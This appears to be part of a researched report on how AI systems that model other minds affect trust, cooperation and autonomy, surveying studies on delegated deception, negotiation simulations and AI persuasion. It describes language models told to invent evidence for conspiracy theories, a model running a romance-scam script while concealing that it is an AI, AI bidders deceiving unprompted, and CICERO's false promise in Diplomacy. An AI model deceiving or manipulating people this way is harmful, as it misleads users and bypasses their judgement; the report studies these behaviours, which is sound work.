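Suppose an agent is buying a car for its owner, who will pay up to $10,000. The seller asks whether she can go above $8,000. The agent could decline to answer, or it could say that $8,000 is all she has.

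Declining to answer keeps the seller ignorant without giving him a false belief, so it is acceptable on all three views. The second answer is a lie. One defence is that both sides know they are bargaining and expect some bluffing, as poker players do. This defence works better for a claim about the owner's limit, which an experienced seller will discount, than for an invented fault in the car, which he may believe.

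Loyalty to the owner is another defence, but it does nothing to justify the agent's lie to the seller, who loses whatever the owner gains. Danaher expects people to want robots that sometimes deceive outsiders for them, as a father might cover for a son who has vandalised something.

The effects also change if everyone uses such agents. Street cites simulations by de Weerd and colleagues in which negotiators that could follow more levels of nested thought scored higher. She worries that people who cannot get or afford a capable agent will keep losing to those who can. A bluff that seems fair between two equally capable negotiators is harder to defend when one side can predict what the other will believe.

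### Do people mind if a machine deceives as part of its job?

In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi and colleagues asked Americans to judge this kind of delegated deception. They recruited 810 people online and analysed the answers of the 424 who completed the survey and passed its attention checks.

Each participant read five stories, about a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, a drug company's spokesperson and a government spokesperson. The deceivers were all human for some participants and all machines for others. The researchers also varied whether the deceiver misled others for the participant's benefit, the participant for someone else's, or one stranger for another's. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how permissible the behaviour was, how much they trusted the deceiver, whether they would pay for its services and how responsible each party was.

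People judged human and machine deceivers almost identically. The estimated difference in permissibility was 0.02 points on the 11-point scale, with a margin of error of about a third of a point. Trust and willingness to buy did not differ significantly either. More surprisingly, participants who imagined being deceived themselves did not judge the deceiver significantly more harshly than those who read about strangers.

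Responsibility was the exception, because participants held the person or organisation that gained from the deception about half a point less responsible when a machine did the deceiving. This gives some support to the premise that no one may be clearly answerable, and suggests that a company could escape a little blame by using software to deceive people. But participants who read about machines could also hold the developers responsible, so some may have seen the blame as shared.

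People who described themselves as more religious, or as having higher social and economic status, found the deception more permissible and trusted the deceivers more, whether human or machine. The researchers warn that their sample does not represent the United States, let alone other cultures.

The stories also made deception easy to excuse, because the deceivers were doing their jobs and acting in their clients' interests. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest that participants saw this as a kind of honesty. People's tolerance may also depend on recent experience. The researchers cite Mell and colleagues, who found that people became more willing to endorse a deceptive agent acting for them after a tough negotiation.

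The survey did not cover malicious or large-scale deception, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the premise that software makes deception easy to repeat. Participants who accepted one misleading advertisement might judge differently if the machine wrote a separate one for every customer, based on the mistakes that customer was likely to make.

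## What happens to trust?

An advertisement built around one customer's likely mistakes works only if the customer takes it at face value, as people usually do. According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie. Without such a trigger, the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them.

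### Why believing is usually reasonable

In *When to believe lies*, Levine asks readers to imagine a world in which people don't believe each other by default and have to assess every piece of information before relying on it. In that world, nobody could learn much from anyone else or plan anything together.

People are also bad at spotting lies as they hear them. Across hundreds of experiments, participants who had to sort truths from lies were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would have scored 50%. Lies are much rarer in ordinary life than in these experiments. Suppose that 95 of every 100 statements a listener hears are true. If she believes them all, she makes five mistakes. If she judges each one and is right 54% of the time, she makes 46. (She would probably do somewhat better than that, because people lean towards belief even after a warning about lies.)

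Lying is also unevenly spread. *A few prolific liars in Japan* cites diary studies in which people told an average of one to two lies a day. Truth-default theory holds that a few prolific liars raise these averages and most people lie infrequently, so it is usually reasonable to believe a stranger.

Believing others by default leaves people open to an occasional lie. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, considers this default advantageous where people are mostly honest and being fooled does little harm. Someone asking a dealer about a car's brakes can't count on either condition.

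The argument is weaker still for machines. One chatbot may talk to millions of people, so if its training gives it a reason to deceive, it can be a prolific liar in all their lives. A good record with most users is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't show how the chatbot treats the rest. The chatbot therapist in Williams and colleagues' experiments gave appropriate advice to 98% of its users.

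People may trust chatbots too easily. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that trust in chatbots forms faster than trust in industrial automation and is often higher and less accurate, partly because people take fluency as a sign of other good qualities. But some users start out distrusting chatbots. When participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) explained their behaviour, 19 said they trusted chatbots by default, 31 said they distrusted them, and 149 did not mention trust.

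### When a trusted machine misleads

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how far a chatbot could shift people's beliefs when allowed to lie. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then discussed it with a language model told to argue for or against it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. An AI fact-checker classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

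| Model and instructions | Average change when it argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, free to invent evidence | +16.1 | −25.3 |
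| Grok 4, free to invent evidence | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models could lie, they were about as effective at raising people's belief in a theory as at lowering it. Large changes in belief, however, more often favored the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Costello and colleagues think the models persuade by supplying a large number of apparent facts, which people cannot check during a conversation. Each conversation opened with the participant's description of the theory, which gave the model some information about them, but the experiments do not show how much that information helped.

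People did not trust AI less just after talking to a lying chatbot. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the model had argued for the theory, and by 0.37 when it had argued against it. Costello and colleagues report in their abstract that the misleading AI increased trust more, but the difference was very small (0.09 standard deviations) and was not statistically significant in the second experiment. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, keeping only the conversations in which the model had followed instructions, trust was slightly higher among people who had heard the case against the theory.

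Deception did not appear to damage trust while people were unaware of it. About a quarter of the checkable claims from the model arguing for the theories were false, but its listeners still rated its arguments as stronger than those of the model arguing against them.

The researchers then told the misled participants that the AI might have used false information, and had a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below its starting level. The new beliefs could therefore be reversed, but the correction came within minutes, from a system that had the whole conversation and the instructions to mislead. Someone fooled by a real deceiver may never receive any correction.

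Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories, but about as effective at debunking them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which it did not argue for the theory at all. In these, it often began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still achieved 64% of the standard model's effect, largely by paltering, which means choosing true facts that give a false impression.

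When researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote the theories, it usually argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, though three of the four advanced models in the last experiment did not.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants spent a week exchanging messages with a human partner and with a language model instructed never to reveal that it was an AI. Both followed the same script for a romance scam, in which a fraudster builds an emotional bond before exploiting it. Participants trusted the model significantly more than the human partners, and significantly more of them complied with a request from it (46%). The result fits Levine's observation that when researchers plant an assistant among the participants in a study, almost nobody suspects the assistant. People don't question whether their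 partner is who it seems to be unless something prompts them to.

### When users notice that something is wrong

In *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States, all of whom said that ChatGPT had given them deceptive answers, and interviewed 12 of them. The researchers borrow the term "banal" deception from the media scholar Simone Natale. It refers to deception that arises from how people respond to a technology and requires no intention from the machine. The most common complaints were about oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated ones (42%). Under the narrower definition of deception used in this report, most of these answers would be errors.

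After the experience, 54.1% of survey participants went on using ChatGPT, 38.6% used it less and only 7.3% stopped. Only about 9% always checked its answers. In the interviews, people said they had become more cautious, but some also came to trust it more as they discovered its advantages. Half of the survey participants held the designers responsible for misleading answers, while 21% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed the users.

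The survey probably overstates how durable trust is, because it included only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and so left out anyone who had given it up earlier. It also could not include people who had been misled without realising it. Continuing to use a tool with more care is sensible if the tool is sometimes out of date, but less clearly so if it deceives users deliberately.

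### How a sceptic can be fooled by the truth

Someone who suspects a machine of lying may decide not to believe anything it says. Sarkadi and colleagues found that in their model this can backfire.

Suppose that in the car sale Donald is cautious and Ivan's trust in him is only 0.4, with the other numbers unchanged. Donald's estimated chance of success falls to 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26, well below his threshold of 0.75, so he gives up on lying and admits that the car isn't safe. But Ivan's trust is also below the threshold at which he would believe Donald. Ivan takes the answer for a lie, concludes that the car is safe and decides to buy it.

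A credulous Ivan, who believes anyone he trusts at 0.25 or more, would have been better off here. The outcome depends on both temperaments:

| With trust at 0.4 | Sceptical Ivan | Credulous Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious Donald tells the truth | Believes the opposite and buys the unsafe car | Believes the truth and doesn't buy |
| Reckless Donald lies | Believes the opposite and doesn't buy | Believes the lie and buys the unsafe car |

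Sarkadi and colleagues call the first outcome "unintended deception" and consider it their most significant result, because it means a deceiver can get what he wants from sceptics without losing anything himself. Donald did not plan this outcome. To plan it, he would have to reason about Ivan's distrust and tell the truth because of it, as in the double bluff, which the researchers note would take a higher order of theory of mind than their agents have.

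The result depends on how the model represents distrust. Ivan can't remain undecided, so when he doesn't believe an answer, he believes its opposite. This can be unreasonable even by his own standards. If trust means the chance that an answer is true, a sceptic whose trust is 0.7 rejects an answer he thinks is 70% likely to be true and accepts its opposite, which he thinks is 30% likely.

If Ivan suspended judgement, he would avoid buying an unsafe car whether Donald lied or told the truth. After hearing Donald's answer, he would still not know whether the car was safe, and his rule is to buy only if it is. But he would also pass up a safe car, unless he could find out from someone else that it was safe.

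Researchers dispute whether distrustful people believe the opposite of what they hear. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) reported a similar effect, in which participants they had made distrustful judged truth-tellers to be more deceitful than liars. The researchers attributed this to false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts this because signs such as blinking and looking away reveal almost nothing about whether someone is lying or telling the truth. Relying on them should produce guesses about as good as chance, and hundreds of earlier results show people doing slightly better than that.

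In his account of the evidence, suspicion makes people better at recognising lies and worse at recognising truths, and the two effects cancel out in experiments. Where most statements are true, suspicion should cause more errors than it prevents. There are signs that this already happens online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 people, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information.

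### When suspicion goes too deep

A person waves to a friend across the street, and the friend doesn't wave back. The friend may not have seen, may have seen and chosen not to respond, or may even have followed the person there to snub them. Each explanation in turn assumes that the friend gave more thought to the person who waved, and the simplest is usually correct.

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, use this example to introduce simulations of what can happen to an agent that always looks for the deeper explanation. They return to the repeated ultimatum game, in which a depth-1 sender fools a depth-0 receiver by posing as a random sender. A depth-2 receiver knows this trick, so it can recognise the deception and even deceive the sender in turn, by refusing low offers to seem harder to satisfy than it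 is.

The same knowledge is a handicap against simpler opponents. When the sender really is random, the depth-2 receiver needs an average of five rounds to recognise this, compared with two for the depth-0 receiver. The depth-2 receiver does much worse against a simple bargainer, because it considers only two possibilities, a scheming sender and a random one. A schemer would have opened with more than the bargainer's near-zero offer to look random, so the receiver concludes that this sender is random. It therefore accepts most of the offers, which gives the bargainer no reason to raise them and means the receiver never sees the evidence that would prove it wrong.

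*Between Prudence and Paranoia* (2023), an earlier version of the work, describes such agents as "losing trust and reward". In these simulations the suspicious receiver loses, while the bargainer keeps more of the money than it would have against a less sophisticated opponent. In a real market both sides can lose, since an honest dealer loses a sale if Ivan walks away from a safe car.

"Paranoia" is also a loose description of the case where suspicion hurts the receiver, since the receiver ends up thinking that the sender is acting randomly, not plotting. Its suspicion kept it from considering the true explanation. The depth-0 receiver had the opposite problem, because it could not consider that the sender might be scheming. Alon and colleagues suggest letting an agent consider opponents of several depths at once, which would require more computing, or letting it reason less deeply once a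 partner has proved harmless. They have not yet tested people in this game, so the link to human paranoia is still a hypothesis.

### What well-placed trust would require

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) says designers should aim for "appropriate reliance" rather than the greatest possible acceptance. Lowering everyone's trust would not achieve this. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more readily in both directions, so a public that distrusted all chatbots would be harder to mislead but also harder to correct.

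People need to base their trust on something a deceiver cannot easily fake. A chatbot can sound warm and confident whether or not it is competent, so a friendly manner is not enough. Of the seven participants in *The Decision to Verify* who mentioned the chatbot's warmth, four counted it against the chatbot. Levine finds that people detect lies much better when they can check facts, judge whether a story is plausible and consider what the speaker has to gain. For a chatbot, that includes what its developer has to gain. Accurate statements can add up to a false picture, so the user has to check the conclusion as well as the individual claims.

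A machine that models its target can limit its lies to matters the target cannot check, so checking also has to cover those matters. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots that give security advice, found that people did not easily recognise a compromised chatbot, especially when the subject was unfamiliar. A car buyer who knows nothing about brakes therefore learns little about a sales program's honesty from its correct answers about mileage and colour, and would do better to have a mechanic check its claims about the brakes.

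## What happens to cooperation?

A buyer who pays a mechanic to check a car's brakes is safer, but she would save the fee if she could rely on the seller. Suspicion also stops some deals that would have left both sides better off. Theory of mind can make these losses larger or smaller, because people use it to help each other as well as to compete.

Suppose a buyer has newborn twins and needs a car that fits a double pushchair. A seller who works this out can show her the right car, and both gain. If he also works out that she is too tired to visit another dealer, he may raise the price. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) cite some evidence that theory of mind mainly serves competition. Other primates, for example, show simple forms of it when they compete for food.

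### Better predictions, better offers

*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) simulates a board game called Colored Trails to measure how much each order of theory of mind helps in a negotiation. Each of the three players starts in the middle of a board of coloured tiles, with four coloured chips and a goal tile to reach. To step onto a tile, a player must give up a chip of the same colour. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and each unused chip earns 5.

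Two of the three players are rival negotiators. Each makes one offer to swap chips with the third player, the responder, who takes whichever offer is better for her or refuses both. All three can see the board, the chips and everyone's goals, so they have little to lie about.

A negotiator without theory of mind learns from past games which offers the responder tends to accept. One with first-order theory of mind puts itself in the other players' places to predict what the rival will offer and what the responder will want. One with second-order theory of mind also considers that the rival may be doing the same.

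When the board and goals stayed the same, two negotiators without theory of mind each gained about 15 points by trading. A negotiator with first-order theory of mind gained 16.8 points against a rival with none. Second-order and third-order theory of mind brought further gains, but only against rivals who also had theory of mind. Fourth-order theory of mind brought no significant gain.

The three players' combined gain rose from about 51 points when neither negotiator had theory of mind to 57 when both reasoned at second order. The responder got all of the increase. Her gain rose from 21.4 points to 28.1, while the negotiators' gains slipped to 14.4 each. The negotiators improved their offers to compete with each other, not to help her, and a second-order negotiator did so only if it expected a good offer from its rival.

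Theory of mind mattered more when the game was less predictable. In the hardest version, every game had a new board, new chips and new goals. With five colours and 25 tiles there are 5²⁵ possible boards, so past games were almost useless as a guide. The negotiator without theory of mind kept asking for all the chips and gained nothing, while its first-order rival gained 22.0 points.

These results depend on the responder knowing exactly what each offer is worth to her. A car buyer who can't judge the brakes doesn't know what the car is worth to her, and a seller who models her well can make a bad offer look like a good one.

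### A buyer who hides what it likes

Deception can appear as soon as one side has something to hide. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, losing a point for each step. The seller knows the distances and sees the choice, but doesn't know which fruit the buyer prefers. The seller then sets prices for a second apple and a second orange, and the buyer buys one of them. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

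Suppose a buyer values an orange at 9.5 points and an apple at 0.5, and loses one point for each step it walks. The orange is nine steps away and the apple is one. A buyer that doesn't model the seller walks to the orange, because it gains half a point there and would lose half a point on the apple. Only a buyer that values oranges at 9 or more would walk that far, so the seller charges just under 9 for the next orange.

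A buyer who models the seller can predict this, so it eats the apple. A trusting seller can infer from this choice only that the apple is worth more than 1 to the buyer. If every value between 1 and 10 is equally likely, the seller expects to earn most by charging 5.25 for the apple and 4.75 for the orange.

| Buyer's first choice | Gain from the first fruit | Price of the second orange | Buyer's total gain | Seller's income |
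|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.5 | About 9 | About 1 | About 9 |
| Apple | −0.5 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4.75 |

(These figures assume a buyer who always takes the better deal. The buyers in the simulation sometimes took the worse one.)

Most of the difference is money that moves from the seller to the buyer. But the combined total also falls from 10 to 9, because the buyer ate a fruit it didn't want. The buyer had some excuse, since if it had chosen honestly, the seller would have used that choice to take nearly all the value of the next orange.

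A seller that models this deceptive buyer ignores the buyer's choice when the chosen fruit is very close, and charges the same prices whatever the exact distance. It still treats a walk to the far fruit as evidence of what the buyer prefers, since few buyers would go that far to mislead it. An honest buyer who prefers the nearby fruit can no longer show this by choosing it.

Alon and colleagues use information theory to measure how much information is lost. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. When the fruits are one and nine steps away, a buyer who ignores the seller and always takes the better deal reveals about 0.47 bits of information about its tastes. The scheming buyer takes the near fruit whatever it prefers, so its choice reveals nothing about its tastes.

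Both sides only tried to earn as much as they could. The researchers did not tell either side to deceive or be suspicious. Alon and colleagues conclude that theory of mind causes this behaviour only in combination with conflicting interests. The buyer would have had no reason to hide its tastes if the seller had wanted it to get the fruit it liked.

People can also become too suspicious to make a good deal. *Cynicism in negotiation* (Ert, Creary and Bazerman, 2014) describes two studies of buyers who were unsure what they were buying but could expect to gain by saying yes. It found that communication with the seller could make buyers more cynical.

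### Does the contest ever end?

If sellers learn to see through buyers, buyers have a reason to think one step further. Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) studies this kind of contest with an evolutionary game, in which successful strategies spread through a population. Some agents deceive and others investigate deception, at different orders of theory of mind. Investigators had to be one order above the deceivers to dominate them. That gives deceivers an incentive to reason more deeply, which puts pressure on investigators to do the same.

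In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon contrasts this prediction with his own results, in which agents that reason too deeply harm themselves by seeing schemes where there are none. The fruit simulation also gives a reason to expect a shorter race. When its designers added a buyer who could model the suspicious seller, that buyer had only a few minor tricks left, because the seller was already ignoring most of the evidence a buyer could fake. In Colored Trails, too, going beyond third-order theory of mind brought no further gains.

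Deep reasoning also takes a lot of computation. An agent that considers 10 kinds of opponent at each level has to solve about 10 planning problems at depth 1 and 1,000 at depth 3. These limits would stop an arms race sooner in a simple game with two fruits than in conversation, where a deceiver has far more options.

### How deception spreads through a society

When deception benefits the deceiver, others may copy it, so the harm can spread beyond a single deal. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) simulates this with a public goods game, a standard model of how people contribute to something that benefits everyone. Here the shared good stands for public knowledge. Each player can contribute 1 unit to a pool, which the game triples and divides equally among everyone who takes part.

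If all five members of a group pay in one unit, each gets back 3 and is 2 ahead. If one member keeps her unit, everyone gets back 2.4, which leaves her 2.4 ahead and the others 1.4 ahead. Each player therefore does better by not paying, but the group does worse. Players can also stay out of the game for a small fixed income.

Some agents punish those who openly refuse to contribute. Deceivers avoid punishment by pretending to contribute, and only investigators can catch them. The table shows the long-run share of each kind of agent when agents always copied a strategy that earned more than their own.

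| Who is in the society | Cooperating | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Punishers, no deceivers | 99% | 0% |
| Punishers and deceivers, no investigators | 19.5% | 61.8% |
| Deceivers, with punishment and investigation done by separate agents | 19–20% | 59–60% |
| Deceivers, with a central body that does both | 13.4% | 60.2% |
| Deceivers, with individuals who do both case by case | 77% | 15.9% |

Individuals who both investigated and punished could restore cooperation, but not reliably. Their share averaged 74% but varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When agents were less strict about copying the better strategy, total cooperation reached only 28%.

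Cooperation also failed if the deceivers were skilled enough. In the model, the mental effort of keeping up the pretence and the risk of leaving evidence both reduce a deceiver's payoff. The formula multiplies both reductions by 1 minus the deceiver's communicative skill, so a deceiver with perfect skill loses nothing and never gets caught. Sarkadi and colleagues set the skill at 0.5 in their main runs. A machine that models its targets well would presumably be more skilled than that, though nobody has measured by how much. This makes the result the most worrying one for such machines.

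A natural response is to add machines that always tell the truth. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, tested this in simulated societies of 900 agents. Some stood for AI systems that never changed their strategy, and the rest tended to copy neighbours who were doing better. There were three strategies, each of which beats one of the others:

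- A deceiver gains 0.1 points from a truth-teller, who loses the same amount.
- An investigator, who is honest but checks what others say, gains 0.15 from a deceiver.
- A truth-teller gains 0.25 on an investigator, who has to pay for the checking.

Without added AI agents, the population kept cycling between strategies. Adding AI truth-tellers made deception more common, because they gave deceivers permanent victims and put investigators at a disadvantage. On a grid where each agent had four neighbours, deception peaked when 13% of the agents were AI truth-tellers, with 85% of the others deceiving. Adding AI investigators made deception less common. They were most effective when they made up 29% of the grid, with 66% of the other agents telling the truth.

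In networks where a few agents have very many connections, as on social media, much smaller numbers of AI agents were enough to change how the others behaved. When 2% of agents were AI truth-tellers, 89% of the others deceived, and when 1% were AI investigators, 74% told the truth. Adding more AI agents could weaken the effect, so a policy that worked in a small trial might work less well when expanded.

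The scoring makes honesty look worse than it is because points measure only who does better than whom. Two truth-tellers who meet score nothing, although in real life they would benefit from being able to rely on each other. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which deception became stable only if agents cared about doing better than others, not if they cared only about their own payoffs. In the public goods game, though, self-interest was enough to make deception common. The AI agents were also no better than anyone else at modelling minds, so the experiment tests the effects of steady honesty or checking, not superior intelligence.

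### Markets run by language models

Experiments with language models support parts of this account. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a used-car market with twelve AI sellers and twelve AI buyers. One deceptive operator controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Buyers could rate sellers after a purchase and see earlier ratings.

When three of the twelve sellers were fraudulent, they took less than 5% of the revenue. When nine were fraudulent, they took between 10% and 17%, depending on which model did the buying. The buyers avoided most of the fraud, but they also bought less, and bids fell from about 10 per round to 6. Some of that drop was probably sensible, since only three honest sellers were left, but some good cars would also have gone unsold because nobody trusted them enough to buy.

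Extra suspicion did not always reduce trade. When half the sellers were fraudulent, the Skeptical Guardian, an addition to the buyers' software, cut the fraudsters' share of revenue by about 30% and left the number of trades roughly the same. Buyers who can compare listings and ratings can distrust one claim and still use other evidence, whereas the sceptical seller in the fruit simulation had only one choice to go on.

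The researchers built deception into that market. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bidding against one another deceived at a rate above 84% without explicit permission. Permission led GPT-5 to put more deception into its bids but did not help it win. When bidding ran over several turns, one group of high-performing models won 80% of the time without explicit permission. With it, they deceived more heavily and won 66% of the time. Moderate deception worked better than heavy deception, perhaps because an obvious exaggeration makes the rest of a bid less believable.

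These results support the prediction that competition can produce deception without an order to deceive. They are weaker evidence about theory of mind, because an agent can learn that exaggeration wins contracts without modelling the person who awards them. To test the idea of an arms race, researchers would have to vary only how deeply the agents model one another.

People also give up shared gains in order to lie. In *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*, Top, de Weerd and colleagues had people play a variant of rock-paper-scissors with 24 actions, in which one player first signals their action. Players mostly lied, even though honest signals made play faster and earned more points.

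### Who loses when only some people have the better negotiator?

In Colored Trails, the rival lost out, not the player on the other side of the deal. The gap was 22 points when every game was new, but only about 2 points when the same game was repeated. Most people buy a car or a house only a few times in their lives, so almost every such negotiation is new to them. Someone bidding for a house without a capable agent, against someone who has one, is in much the same position as the negotiator who gained nothing.

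The other party to a negotiation may gain, but mainly if several capable negotiators compete. A second-order negotiator without a serious rival kept the benefit for itself. If one large company had the only good negotiating agent, its customers would have little reason to expect better offers.

When one side can hide what it wants or infer what the other wants, the side that models the other less deeply tends to lose directly. The buyer's trick with the apple cut the seller's income from about 9 points to 4.75. Alon and colleagues found the same pattern in the repeated ultimatum game, where an agent that reasoned one level deeper than its partner increased its share of the money.

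Giving everyone a better agent would remove the imbalance but not necessarily the losses. Once the seller in the fruit simulation could recognize the trick, it also stopped believing honest buyers. People who had never deceived anyone would then be worse off because of precautions taken against other people's agents.

### The case for machines that understand groups

Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025) are more hopeful in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*. They review evidence that people's theory of mind predicts how well their groups perform, and suggest that AI systems with the same ability would improve groups in similar ways. They use "collective intelligence" to mean, roughly, that a group processes more information together than its members would separately. For example, a hospital's AI assistant could notice that a surgeon doesn't know about a patient's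 allergy and that the nurse assumes she does, and then tell the surgeon.

They put this forward as a hypothesis, and some of their evidence is indirect. One example is S#, a program that learned to cooperate with people in repeated games about as well as people cooperate with each other. Its success depended heavily on "cheap talk", messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect the payoffs. S# shows that machines can cooperate with people, but it combined simple strategies and signals, so it is weaker evidence that a detailed model of other minds would help.

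Their other main example is CICERO, the Diplomacy program, which planned its moves by predicting what the other players would do. It coordinated well enough with people to beat expert players. But in the game described earlier, its alliance with Germany and its false promise to England both depended on predicting how another player would respond. Harré and colleagues' case is strongest for teams like the one in the hospital, whose members all want the same result. In Diplomacy only one player can come first, so a player may have reason to turn on any ally.

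## What happens to human autonomy?

Deception can make people lose control over a choice even though they make it themselves. England's player still chose every move after CICERO's false promise, but judged which moves were sensible based on a belief that CICERO had supplied.

### What autonomy requires

Autonomy here means forming beliefs and making choices through one's own reasoning, with adequate information. It does not require reasoning alone or knowing everything. A car buyer who relies on a mechanic's report acts autonomously if she has good reason to trust him and can question what he tells her.

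Persuading someone with reasons respects her autonomy because she decides whether the reasons are good enough. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a set of studies from Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe rational persuasion as open about its aim. The persuader gives the listener evidence and time to reflect, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when she examines it.

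Donald's lie about the BMW gets around that scrutiny by giving Ivan a false premise to reason from. Other kinds of manipulation interfere with the reasoning itself. For example, a seller might frighten a buyer about driving her children home. She learns nothing new about either car, and she decides before she has thought it over.

Akbulut and colleagues build on a framework by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) and distinguish two harms. Manipulation always causes "process harm", because it bypasses the person's judgement. It causes "outcome harm" only if it works and leaves the person worse off. A seller who frightens a buyer into purchasing a safe car at a fair price causes process harm but not outcome harm.

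People fear that machines that model minds will find each person's weakness, or the argument that works on them, and use it to steer them. If that is right, a machine with information about its target should be much more persuasive than one without it.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

The largest test so far suggests that AI persuasion relies on something simpler than knowledge of the individual. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. On average across set-ups, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

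The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that depend on understanding the listener did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive. They were moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences and builds on them.

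The number of checkable claims a model made was the best predictor of persuasion. Across strategies, each extra claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. But the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use facts, and 78% of the time with other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate.

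Whether this is deception depends on the purpose of the false claims. If they were the means of persuasion, more false claims should have persuaded more people. The researchers found no such pattern after controlling for the total number of claims, and a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. This second comparison is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than the result of a functional intention to deceive. They damage autonomy either way, because even a person who reasons carefully lacks adequate information if the claims are false.

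The same emphasis on quantity explains how AI systems beat skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with human persuaders competing for cash prizes. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and researched them in advance. Many of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place.

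| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

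In a conversation of median length, 14 minutes, a persuader who makes 37 claims presents a new one about every 23 seconds, which is too fast for the listener to check them. Participants were also bad at sensing which claims were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up. A persuader can therefore be open about their aim and offer only evidence, yet still prevent the scrutiny that makes persuasion respectful.

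Hackenburg and colleagues cannot explain why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Perhaps a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular listener is most receptive to. If so, quantity substitutes for modelling the listener's mind, because a persuader who knew the right argument could make only that one.

The AI also changed what people did. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision four and a half months later. The effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. It is somewhat reassuring for their autonomy that people mostly returned to their earlier views, but any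 donation or vote they had made in the meantime would still count.

### Does it help to know the person?

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments tested three methods of personalisation. Some models received the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. Others were trained on conversations labelled with such information and with demographic details. A third group used a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade the participant. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

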